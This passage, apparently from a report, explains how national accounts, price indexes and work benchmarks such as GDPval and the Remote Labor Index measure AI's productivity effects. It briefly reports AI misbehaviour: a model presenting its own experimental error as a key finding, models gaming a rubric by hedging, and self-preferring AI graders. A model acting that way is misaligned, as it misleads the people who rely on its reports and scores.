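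When statisticians divide revenue by an index of revenue received per hour, measured output equals hours worked by construction, so measured output per hour is always 1.0. The same is true of government services whose output statisticians do not measure. Statistics Norway's preference for invoiced rates is sensible when firms discount their hourly rates, but it would lead to the same result if a firm with fixed fees calculated its rate by dividing each fee by the hours spent.

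The mix of staff affects measured productivity. Suppose each review used to take a junior lawyer 8 hours at $250 an hour and a partner 2 hours at $500, and AI removes 6 of the junior's hours and none of the partner's. The bill falls from $3,000 to $1,500. Neither lawyer's rate has changed, so a price index that tracks each grade of staff separately stays flat, and measured output per hour rises by 25%, from $300 to $375. The true gain is 150%, because each review now takes 4 hours instead of 10. Statisticians record a gain only because AI removed the cheaper hours.

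Firms may also raise their rates because each hour now achieves more. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Rates Report 2026* (2025) sums up what law firms have come to believe about pricing as "Deliver more value per hour and you can charge more per hour." If the legal team raised its rate to $500, a client would pay $2,000 for a review, a third less than before. An index of hourly rates would rise by 67%, and measured output per hour would again stay the same.

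The price of US legal services was 7.5% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index*. It rose by 4.7% between December and January alone. Law firms usually reset their hourly rates early in the year, which suggests that these rates weigh heavily in the index. If AI had also cut the hours per matter by 5% over the year and firms had not reported it, the price of a matter would actually have risen by only about 2%.

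The error can go the other way if quality falls. Suppose the 4-hour review misses problems that the 10-hour review used to catch, and clients who understood this would value it 30% less. Then 100 new reviews are worth 70 old ones, and output per hour has risen 1.75-fold. Measured output per hour would still rise 2.5-fold if statisticians used an index of the contract's price, because they would be treating the two reviews as the same service.

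### When competition reveals the gain

Competition might push fees towards costs, since rival firms can buy the same tool, and the gain would then show up as lower prices.

If statisticians track the price of the contract, they can measure the productivity gain even without competition. Whether the fee is $3,000, $1,500 or $1,200, revenue and the index change in the same proportion, so real output stays the same. Competition determines whether the firm or its clients keep the savings.

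If statisticians track list hourly rates, measured productivity misses more of the gain as competition lowers the fee. Measured output per hour rises by the full 2.5-fold at a fee of $3,000, by 25% at $1,500, and not at all at $1,200, where clients pay only for the 4 hours. A law firm with no rivals would therefore appear much more productive than the same firm in a competitive market.

Competition can still help indirectly, by pushing firms to quote a price for a defined piece of work. Statisticians can track a fee for reviewing a standard supply contract in a way they cannot track a bill for 37 hours. However, fixed fees often depend on hours too. Victoria Law Foundation's *Pricing Practice*, a study of lawyers in Victoria, Australia, found that time appeared central to pricing even among lawyers who offered fixed fees. Many offered fixed fees only for matters whose length they could predict,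 and clients had little opportunity to negotiate. A fee based on expected hours should fall once the lawyer expects to spend fewer, but clients with so little bargaining power may wait some time for the reduction.

Clients can also put pressure on prices by leaving. The Thomson Reuters Institute, which published the rates report, says that clients are becoming more cost-conscious and moving work to cheaper providers, while law firms' revenue now depends more on rate increases than on demand. Statisticians can easily miss the savings from switching providers. Suppose the legal team keeps charging $3,000 for a review and a new AI-based provider offers an equally good one for $1,200. If all the clients switch, spending falls from $300,000 to $120,000, but neither provider has changed its price. An index that follows each provider separately therefore stays at 100, and output appears to fall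 by 60%.

To avoid this, statisticians would have to treat the two reviews as the same service and record the $1,800 difference as a price cut. Griliches's example of gall bladder operations raised the same problem, but doctors could at least compare how patients recovered. With legal advice, even the client may not know whether the cheaper review is as good.

### Software and the cost of writing it

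Software raises the same problem in a different form, because companies write much of it for themselves and never sell it. Even when they do sell it, the accounts do not show what AI contributed. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, uses it to write a custom program and sells the program for $100. The AI supplier adds $25 to GDP and the software company adds $75. The total would also be $100 if programmers had written the whole program and sold it at the same price. Any productivity gain goes into the company's operating surplus, where statisticians cannot separate it from other income. The gain can appear in real GDP only if the price index for custom software reflects it.

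Software that a company writes for itself has no price, so BEA values it at cost. BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in each industry by their pay, then by about 2.02 to cover other costs. It halves the result because it assumes they spend half their time on new or improved software (Fleming 2024, *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*).

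A bank with 100 developers earning $150,000 each would therefore record $15.15 million of software investment. That figure does not change if AI lets the same developers write twice as much, and it halves if the bank keeps 50 developers and writes as much software as before. If AI takes over routine maintenance and the developers spend 80% of their time on new software, BEA still counts half their time as investment.

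Therefore, only the price index can capture a fall in the cost of producing software. BEA's earlier indexes for in-house software relied partly on programmers' pay and did not adjust for gains in their productivity. Suppose pay rises by 4% and the same number of programmers write 10% more software. Costs rise by 4%, an index of pay alone also rises by 4%, and the recorded volume of software stays flat.

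BEA now adjusts the index for productivity growth. If its estimate of that growth were 10%, the index would fall by about 6% and the recorded volume would rise by about 10%, which is the correct amount. If the estimate were 3%, the index would rise by 1% and the recorded volume by only 3%. The index also draws on the licence prices of software that companies sell.

Fleming thinks the adjustment is too small. He treats a company's IT department as a producer whose output has no market price, and estimates that price from changes in the department's input costs and productivity. The inputs include developers, computing equipment, cloud services and open-source software. He estimates that software prices fell by 6.4% a year between 2015 and 2021, while the official index fell by 2.0%. Over six years, that difference means the same spending bought about 32% more software than the official figures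 show. Correcting the index would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to measured US GDP growth.

Fleming's figure comes from a model, so it depends on how well he measured developers' productivity. But it is consistent with work he cites by David Byrne and Carol Corrado, which found software prices falling by 3.5% to 5.5% a year in different periods between 1994 and 2014, compared with an official decline of 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. Fleming's data end in 2021, before companies widely adopted generative AI for writing code, so those tools cannot have caused the gap. If developers' productivity has grown faster since then, the gap will have widened unless BEA's adjustment has kept up.

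The price index for software licences has a similar weakness. When a publisher releases a much improved version of a program, BLS values the improvements at what they cost to develop, divided by the number of licences sold of the previous version. Suppose the price rises from $500 to $550 and the new features cost $10 million to develop, or $100 for each of 100,000 licences. Subtracting that $100 from the new price gives $450, a fall of 10%. If AI cuts the cost of developing the same features to $4 million, the adjustment shrinks to $40 a licence and the measured price rises by 2%, even though buyers pay the same amount for the same program.

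### When consumers stop paying

Price indexes may never include some of AI's output, because consumers get it free. Suppose a household pays a lawyer $500 a year to write letters to its landlord, and a free chatbot then writes them just as well. The household spends the $500 on other things. If the lawyer finds other paid work, GDP stays the same and the household is better off by $500. If the lawyer finds none, GDP falls by up to $500, although the household still gets its letters.

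Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, call this output-saving technical change. Ordinary technical progress is resource-saving: producers make more from the same labour and capital, and the gain appears in TFP. Output-saving change lets consumers get more benefit from the same purchases. Hulten and Nakamura reduce the difference to one equation:

Growth in living standards = θ + growth in output per worker

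Here θ is the rate at which consumers get better at turning what they buy into well-being. If output per worker grows by 1.5% a year and θ is 0.5%, living standards grow by 2%, but the national accounts show only 1.5%.

To put a value on θ, Hulten and Nakamura ask how much less a person could spend and still be as well off as before. The household with the chatbot could live as well as it used to on $49,500 instead of $50,000, so the gain is worth $500. They add such gains to GDP to get what they call expanded GDP, which is $50,500 for this household.

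They had search engines, online maps and product reviews in mind, and they offer a theory without estimating the size of the gains. Measuring the gains requires asking or inferring what people would pay for something they get free. If the chatbot's letters are worse than the lawyer's, the full $500 overstates the gain. They also assume in their equation that the improvement uses no resources. They warn that innovation that does use resources does not bring the same benefit, and AI companies spend heavily on innovation.

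The idea applies only to consumers, because a company that uses a free chatbot for its letters lowers its own costs, and the saving can show up in its measured productivity. But many people use AI without paying. Coyle and Poquiz report that in 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than one user in 25 paid for that service. Where users would otherwise have paid a professional, AI has replaced paid work, and the official figures show a fall in that profession's output.

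### What the 2025 accounting standard changes

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for compiling GDP. Before the latest revision, a guidance note from the UN Statistics Division pointed out that the standard did not define AI and recommended ways to make AI visible in the accounts. The 2025 edition lists AI separately as a subcategory of computer software, according to Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. Countries are to value AI that they buy at market prices and AI that they develop in-house at cost. Some countries may struggle to report AI separately. According to the UN Statistics Division, countries' comments on the proposal included concerns about whether they could compile separate figures for software, AI and data.

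The new line will show how much firms invest in AI systems but not how much legal or consulting work those systems do, because statisticians will still divide a law firm's revenue by a price index to get its output. Much of the AI that professionals use will also be hard to find in the accounts. Coyle and Poquiz note that surveys usually lump AI services with other software purchases, and that AI often reaches users inside programs they already have, such as Microsoft 365. They also object to valuing AI-generated material at cost. An advertising image or software that a company uses for years counts as an investment, but if AI produces it for almost nothing, its recorded value is close to zero however useful it is.

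The 2025 SNA also treats data as an asset, which extends the cost method to more office work. Guidance from the United Nations sets a target of 2029 to 2030 for countries to adopt the changes. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, describes how BEA plans to measure the data that organisations produce for their own use:

Investment in data = cost factor × sum over occupations (share of time spent creating data × average pay × number of employees)

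The cost factor covers expenses other than labour. BEA estimates the share of time at 90% for data entry keyers and 25% for paralegals. By this method, US investment in data was $875 billion in 2024, and including it raises average annual GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

If a company replaces eight of its ten data entry keyers with AI and still collects the same data, the keyers' contribution to recorded investment falls by 80%. The company's spending on AI has little effect on recorded investment, because BEA takes the cost factor from two computing industries and averages it over ten years.

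BEA then converts this investment into volume with a price index, which it builds from costs because there are no sales:

Growth in price = growth in the cost of labour and other inputs − average TFP growth over the past five years

The TFP growth also comes from the two computing industries. Suppose input costs rise by 4% a year and TFP by 1%, so the price of data rises by 3%. Then AI raises TFP by 11% in one year, after which growth returns to 1%. The price of data should fall by 7% that year, but the index uses average TFP growth over five years, which is only 3%, so the index rises by 1%. The official figures understate growth in the volume of data by about 8 points that year, then overstate it by about 2 points in each of the next four years, until they have caught up.

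They catch up only if statisticians measure TFP in the two industries correctly. One industry consists of companies that design and program computer systems for clients, and Fleming reports that 97% of their revenue comes from labour services. If statisticians deflate that revenue with hourly rates, they will also miss the gain in TFP, and the adjustment will not correct the price of data.

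## Benchmarks built from professional tasks

A price index can show AI's effect on a profession only after firms have adopted the tools and billed their clients. Since 2025, AI developers and research groups have also tried a more direct method, in which they give an AI system a task that a professional has already done and have people judge the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It can measure what AI can do, the first of the six quantities that reports tend to mix up, before any firm has adopted the system.

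### Building a work benchmark

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had a language model label every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital.

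Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced. About five reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. The published tasks take a professional nearly 7 hours on average.

For the grading, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked them. A single comparison took over an hour on average. The headline figure is the win rate, which usually includes ties:

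Win rate = (comparisons the AI won + comparisons that ended in a tie) ÷ all comparisons

Each model attempted every published task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score comes from 1,980 comparisons. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the name "Grok" occasionally appeared in the output of xAI's model.

Other benchmarks use a rubric, a list of criteria that the result must meet. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test by the freelance platform Upwork on 322 jobs that freelancers had finished and clients had accepted. Experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the result met every critical one. This rule is stricter than averaging. Suppose a contract review has 20 criteria, all critical, and an AI tool meets each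 of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but only 36% of its reviews meet all 20.

A win rate doesn't show how much paid work AI could take over. A model that wins or ties half of its comparisons has matched professionals on half of a chosen set of tasks, which is far from doing half of the work behind $3 trillion in pay. The time saved also depends on how long checking takes. GPT-5 finished its GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the professionals, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a speed-up of only 1.12 times if an expert checks each result and redoes the unsatisfactory ones.

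### GDPval's scores since 2025

In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 reached about 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, including 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

Later models have scored even higher on the published tasks but lower on new ones. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks for testing AI, added its own tasks to GDPval. Five 2026 models on its leaderboard scored between 79% and 86% on the published tasks and between 58% and 65% on the extended set. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the published tasks (78.6%) and highest on the extended set (65.3%), while Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%.

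Mercor's tasks may be harder, but because the drop ranges from 13 to 27 points, they would have to be much harder for some models than for others. Some developers may instead have trained their models on the published tasks or on close imitations. Mercor has a commercial interest in the idea that public benchmarks become less reliable over time, but independent evidence supports that idea. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tested nine older benchmarks that link the scores of earlier and later models, and six showed a pattern consistent with such contamination. Removing the suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but considerably changed the distances between them. Scores are therefore better evidence of which model is stronger than of how much stronger it is.

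### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole projects that people had already been paid to do. The researchers, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work a person delivered. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours.

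Three evaluators judge whether each AI deliverable satisfies the brief at least as well as the human one and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. For example, one video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

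Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. But two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. High agreement on work this poor doesn't show how reliably people would judge borderline work. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex.

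The first scores also understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham report that the agents had one hour per project and little relevant software preinstalled. The research team later extended the time limit and added software, but in February 2026 the best score was still only 4%. By the summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models also ran with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so better models explain only part of the increase.

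### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

In October 2025, AI nearly matched professionals on one benchmark and could do almost nothing on the other. Both give credit when the AI's work is as good as the human's, so the pass marks don't explain the gap, but the tasks are very different. Brand and Burnham's comparison includes a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which Mercor built from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

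| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them from their own work | Experts wrote them, then revised them to be harder for AI | Mostly freelancers' finished projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | A written answer | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
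| Best score later in 2026 | 86.0% on published tasks, 65.3% on Mercor's extended set | 68.6%, after Mercor revised it | 15.8% |

One GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. A project in the Remote Labor Index is to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate five of its features. AI models from 2025 handled text far better than video or 3D design, and the few freelance projects they completed mainly involved sound, images, report writing and simple code.

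Task length matters too, since win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer. But length doesn't fully explain the results, because models did worse on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks than on GDPval's seven-hour ones. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects, while GDPval supplies only what the task requires.

Any overall figure for "knowledge work" depends on how much of each kind of task it includes. Using the February 2026 scores, the average would be 60% for a firm whose work was 80% GDPval-like documents and 20% multimedia projects, and 18% for a firm with the opposite mix. The 240 freelance projects leave out most of what lawyers and consultants do, and GDPval leaves out much of what designers do.

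### Time horizons

The research organisation METR summarises a model's ability as a length of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. Every model then attempted the tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

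Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 succeeds on 50% of the tasks that take a person 8 hours, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An employer who wants an 80% success rate would therefore say the same model has a horizon of 2 hours.

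In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and forecasters often extend this trend. Leading models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Estimates of the horizon become less certain as models improve. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

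The horizon measures how long humans take on tasks with clear instructions and results that researchers can check, not how long a model can work without supervision. A client who asks whether to sell a business has not yet defined a task. One adviser might spend an hour on the question and another a month, so it has no fixed length. Drucker thought the hardest part of knowledge work was defining the task, which a benchmark's designers do before the model starts.

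Models do much worse when they have to do the research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to discover a new method for training models, as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could choose their own ideas and experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best result was 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The test covers a single, hard research problem, and the same models would look far more capable on well-specified software tasks.

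### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. People graded each output against a rubric of what Epoch expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

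The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this score does not mean the models were 65% of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a human employee had submitted it. The models also tended to score points on the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the length limit for the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

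In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

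Two models with different strengths can tie on such an index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee compares the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra led by 166 points to 164 overall because of its mathematics results, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Most of the benchmarks in an index test very little of the judgement and taste that research planning and graphic design need.

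*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, so the 17-point gap does not make Fable 5.2 the better model for every employer.

Epoch found that no model met the standard on any task, but this partly reflects how it maintains the test. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. If a benchmark drops each task that AI masters, its share of automated tasks stays at zero no matter how many tasks the organisation hands over to AI.

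### Errors in the grading

Experts who compared the same GDPval deliverables agreed only 71% of the time. Suppose there are no ties and each grader picks the better deliverable 82% of the time, which would produce about that level of agreement. A model whose work was always worse would then win 18% of its comparisons, and a model whose work was always better would win only 82%. Random grading errors therefore make weak models look better and strong models look worse. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so graders must err less than 18% of the time on weak models' work, presumably because very poor work is easy to recognise.

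Graders can also mistake polish for quality. In the original GDPval results, GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and Claude had the higher win rate. GPT-5's win rate rose by about five points when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it long instructions, mostly about checking its files for visual faults, and had it choose the best of four attempts. Clients value a well-formatted report, so some of this gain is real. But evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on a deliverable that took a person 29 hours. That is enough time to notice a corrupted file but probably too little to find a wrong dimension in an architect's drawing.

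Rubrics have a different weakness in that they can reward hedging. In July 2026, Mercor (2026) found that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by hedging aggressively. An adviser who listed every possible conclusion would include the right one but wouldn't help the client. Mercor revised the benchmark so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit.

Using AI models as graders makes grading cheaper but adds another bias. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, a little less often than the experts agreed with each other. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an automated grader could raise scores for work that a person would reject.

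Errors in reference answers can also make AI look worse than it is, because a grader who trusts a wrong reference will mark a model's correct answer wrong.

Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 research calculations correctly, but the reference answers to four of those 49 are wrong and nobody checks them. The model scores 90% instead of 98%, and four of its five apparent failures are mistakes in the answer key. As models improve, such mistakes account for a larger share of their apparent failures. A benchmark with errors in 5% of its reference answers would give a perfect model a score of 95%.

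When graders compare two pieces of work, a poor human reference makes the AI look better because it is easier to beat. The freelancers received an average of $41 for handing over old projects, so they had little reason to choose their best. But an expert who knows that other experts will grade a deliverable may take more care than usual, which would make the AI look worse.

### Errors in the choice of tasks

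Benchmark designers have to choose tasks that somebody can grade. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. If AI is worse at the excluded tasks than at the rest, as the results on open-ended tasks suggest, leaving them out makes it look more capable than it would be in a job.

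A detailed request can also complete part of the task for the model. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 performed worse on the shortened requests and had the most trouble working out the missing context. Junior employees often get requests more like the shortened ones.

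An employee can ask questions, but in all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham compare, the model receives one set of instructions and delivers one result, without showing a draft or responding to comments. Some mistakes that a client would have corrected with one sentence therefore count as complete failures. Some avoidable mistakes also count as complete failures when a test doesn't give the model software it would have in an office, as was the case in the first version of the Remote Labor Index.

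Benchmarks made of difficult tasks also understate what AI can do in ordinary work. Mercor's experts used AI to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and a lawyer's typical week contains many simpler ones. The standard for success also affects the results. An MIT study covered by Fortune (2026) set a lower bar, "minimally sufficient" work, but success rates were still lower in legal and IT jobs than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance occupations.

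Finally, expert grading does not measure what happens when a deliverable is used. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to a human's as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables, but a win rate counts a catastrophic loss the same as a loss over missing detail. Some serious errors would not count as losses because graders would miss them. Two law firms and their clients reviewed the papers that ended JPMorgan's security on the General Motors loan, and none of them saw the mistake, so a grader with an hour would probably have missed it too. Fortune reports that in 2025 the consultancy Deloitte produced reports for government clients in Australia and Canada that contained numerous fabrications. The reports looked finished and professional, and the errors emerged only when somebody examined their contents.

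## Exposure scores, usage records and token counts

A benchmark covers only tasks that somebody has written up and can grade. To cover every occupation, researchers rate what AI could do, study records of how people use it, survey workers and firms, or count the text that AI systems process. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, give a formula that helps to sort out what each measure contributes:

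Gain in national output = sum over all tasks of (task's share of all work × share of its workers who use AI for it × productivity gain for those who do)

Suppose drafting documents makes up 5% of all work, 40% of the people who draft use AI to do it, and AI raises their drafting output by half. National output then rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1%. Most of the measures below capture one of these three factors or a mixture. Even with all three, the formula gives the gain in output, not the amount of labour replaced.

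### How an exposure score is built

An exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do or speed up. Many later studies adapted the method of *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. People and a language model rated every task on whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering its quality.

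A task is labeled E0 if the answer is no, E1 if an ordinary chatbot would be enough, and E2 if it would take extra software built around the model, such as a search tool for private documents. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also has its raters assume that the worker has average expertise and a laptop, and always counts decisions that require a professional credential as E0.

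The table applies the rubric by hand to eight typical tasks of a paralegal.

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters and contracts | E1 | A chatbot can write a first draft |
| Summarise witness statements | E1 | The text fits into a chat |
| Proofread documents | E1 | The text fits into a chat |
| Research statutes and past cases | E2 | Needs a link to a legal database |
| Find relevant papers in a client's files | E2 | Needs access to private files |
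| Track court deadlines | E2 | Needs a link to the firm's calendar |
| Interview witnesses in person | E0 | Needs a person |
| Deliver papers to the court | E0 | Needs a person |

Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three scores. The first, α, is the share of tasks labelled E1. β is α plus half the share labelled E2, and ζ is α plus all of that share. The paralegal scores 3 ÷ 8 = 0.38 on α, 4.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56 on β and 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 on ζ.

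A score of 0.75 means that AI can at least halve the time spent on six of the eight tasks, not that it can do three-quarters of the job. If the eight tasks take equal time and AI exactly halves six of them, the paralegal's hours fall by 37.5%. If the interviews and deliveries take up half the week, hours fall by 25%, but the score is still 0.75 because every task counts equally, however long it takes. A tool that saves 45% of the time on a task adds nothing to the score, and one that saves 95% adds the same as one that saves 50%. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) lowered the threshold to 25% because its tasks were as broad as "problem solving" and AI might help with only some of the steps.

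The ratings also depend on the rater. Bick and colleagues cite work by Yin, Vu and Persico, who applied the 2023 method with newer language models as raters and got notably different scores. Some change is reasonable because newer models can do more, but two studies of "exposed" occupations may therefore cover different groups. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tracks how each occupation's score changes between stages of AI development, so its ratings aren't fixed at one date.

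Exposure scores ignore price, so a free tool and one that costs $500 a contract get the same rating. Raters assume equal quality without looking at finished work, whereas GDPval's graders compared actual deliverables. The scores also don't measure whether anyone uses the tool, and *GPTs are GPTs* defines exposure without separating uses that help workers from uses that displace them. Economists still use these scores to compare employment across occupations and to forecast growth.

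### Sorting conversations into tasks

AI companies can see what people do with their products. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published the latest edition of its Economic Index on 26 June. *Working with AI* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, covered 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had released no newer data by August 2026.

In each case, a language model reads a sample of conversations and matches each one to a task or activity in O*NET. Anthropic originally assigned one task to each conversation. OpenAI classifies each message, using the previous ten as context. Microsoft allows several activities per conversation and separates the user's goal from the AI's action. When someone asks how to repair a printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to give instructions.

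Bick and colleagues show what the resulting shares mean:

Task's share of conversations = (task's share of work × share of its workers who use AI for it × conversations per use) ÷ total conversations

Suppose 100 people in a company write legal briefs, and half of them use AI, sending 20 messages per brief. Another 500 people answer customers' letters, and 10% of them use AI, sending 2 messages per letter. If each AI user finishes one item, the usage record contains 1,000 messages about briefs and 100 about letters. Briefs make up 91% of the messages, although each task has 50 AI users and five times as many people answer letters.

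Real data show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the researchers' Claude sessions that Anthropic examined, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

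Few people outside the companies can check the classifications. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic acknowledges that the data are concentrated in a few laboratories, which often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves. In a 2026 pilot, it gave three outside groups aggregate data for studies they designed, but it still ran the data collection.

### Automation, augmentation and time saved

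Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when the user gives little input. The user may hand over a whole task, such as translating a document, or ask for an edit and then send a correction. If the user works through the task with Claude or asks it to explain something, the conversation counts as augmentation. In Anthropic's September 2025 classification, automation made up 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software call the model, and about 50% of use on its chat site.

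The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe the form of a conversation, which is a poor guide to whether AI replaced paid work. If a lawyer has Claude summarise a contract and then spends an hour negotiating from the summary, the conversation is labelled automation, even though the lawyer is still handling the deal. A shopkeeper might draft a lease over many rounds of questions instead of hiring a lawyer. That conversation is labelled augmentation, even though a lawyer lost the work.

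The automation label also depends on the product. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool that works more independently, the median session had a single human prompt. Anthropic found that the kinds of request were similar. If users move from chat to Claude Code, the measured share of automation can rise even though they still publish the same posts.

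To estimate time saved, researchers ask a model to judge from the transcript how long a person would have needed without AI:

Time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ estimated time without AI)

Suppose Claude estimates that a summary would have taken a lawyer 120 minutes, and the conversation took 15. The estimated saving is 87.5%. If the lawyer then spends 45 minutes checking the summary outside the chat, the total is 60 minutes and the true saving is 50%. If the lawyer could also have written it in 60 minutes without AI, there is no saving. If nobody would have written the summary without AI, the 15 minutes are additional work. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if a user reuses a template from one conversation for a year.

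Tamkin and McCrory used such estimates in 2025 to calculate a national productivity gain. According to Bick and colleagues, Tamkin and McCrory assumed that everybody would use AI for the tasks that suit it. The result is therefore the gain that could occur under full adoption, and both the task times and the adoption rate are assumptions. Testing the assumed task times requires experiments that time people with and without AI.

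### Asking workers what they use AI for

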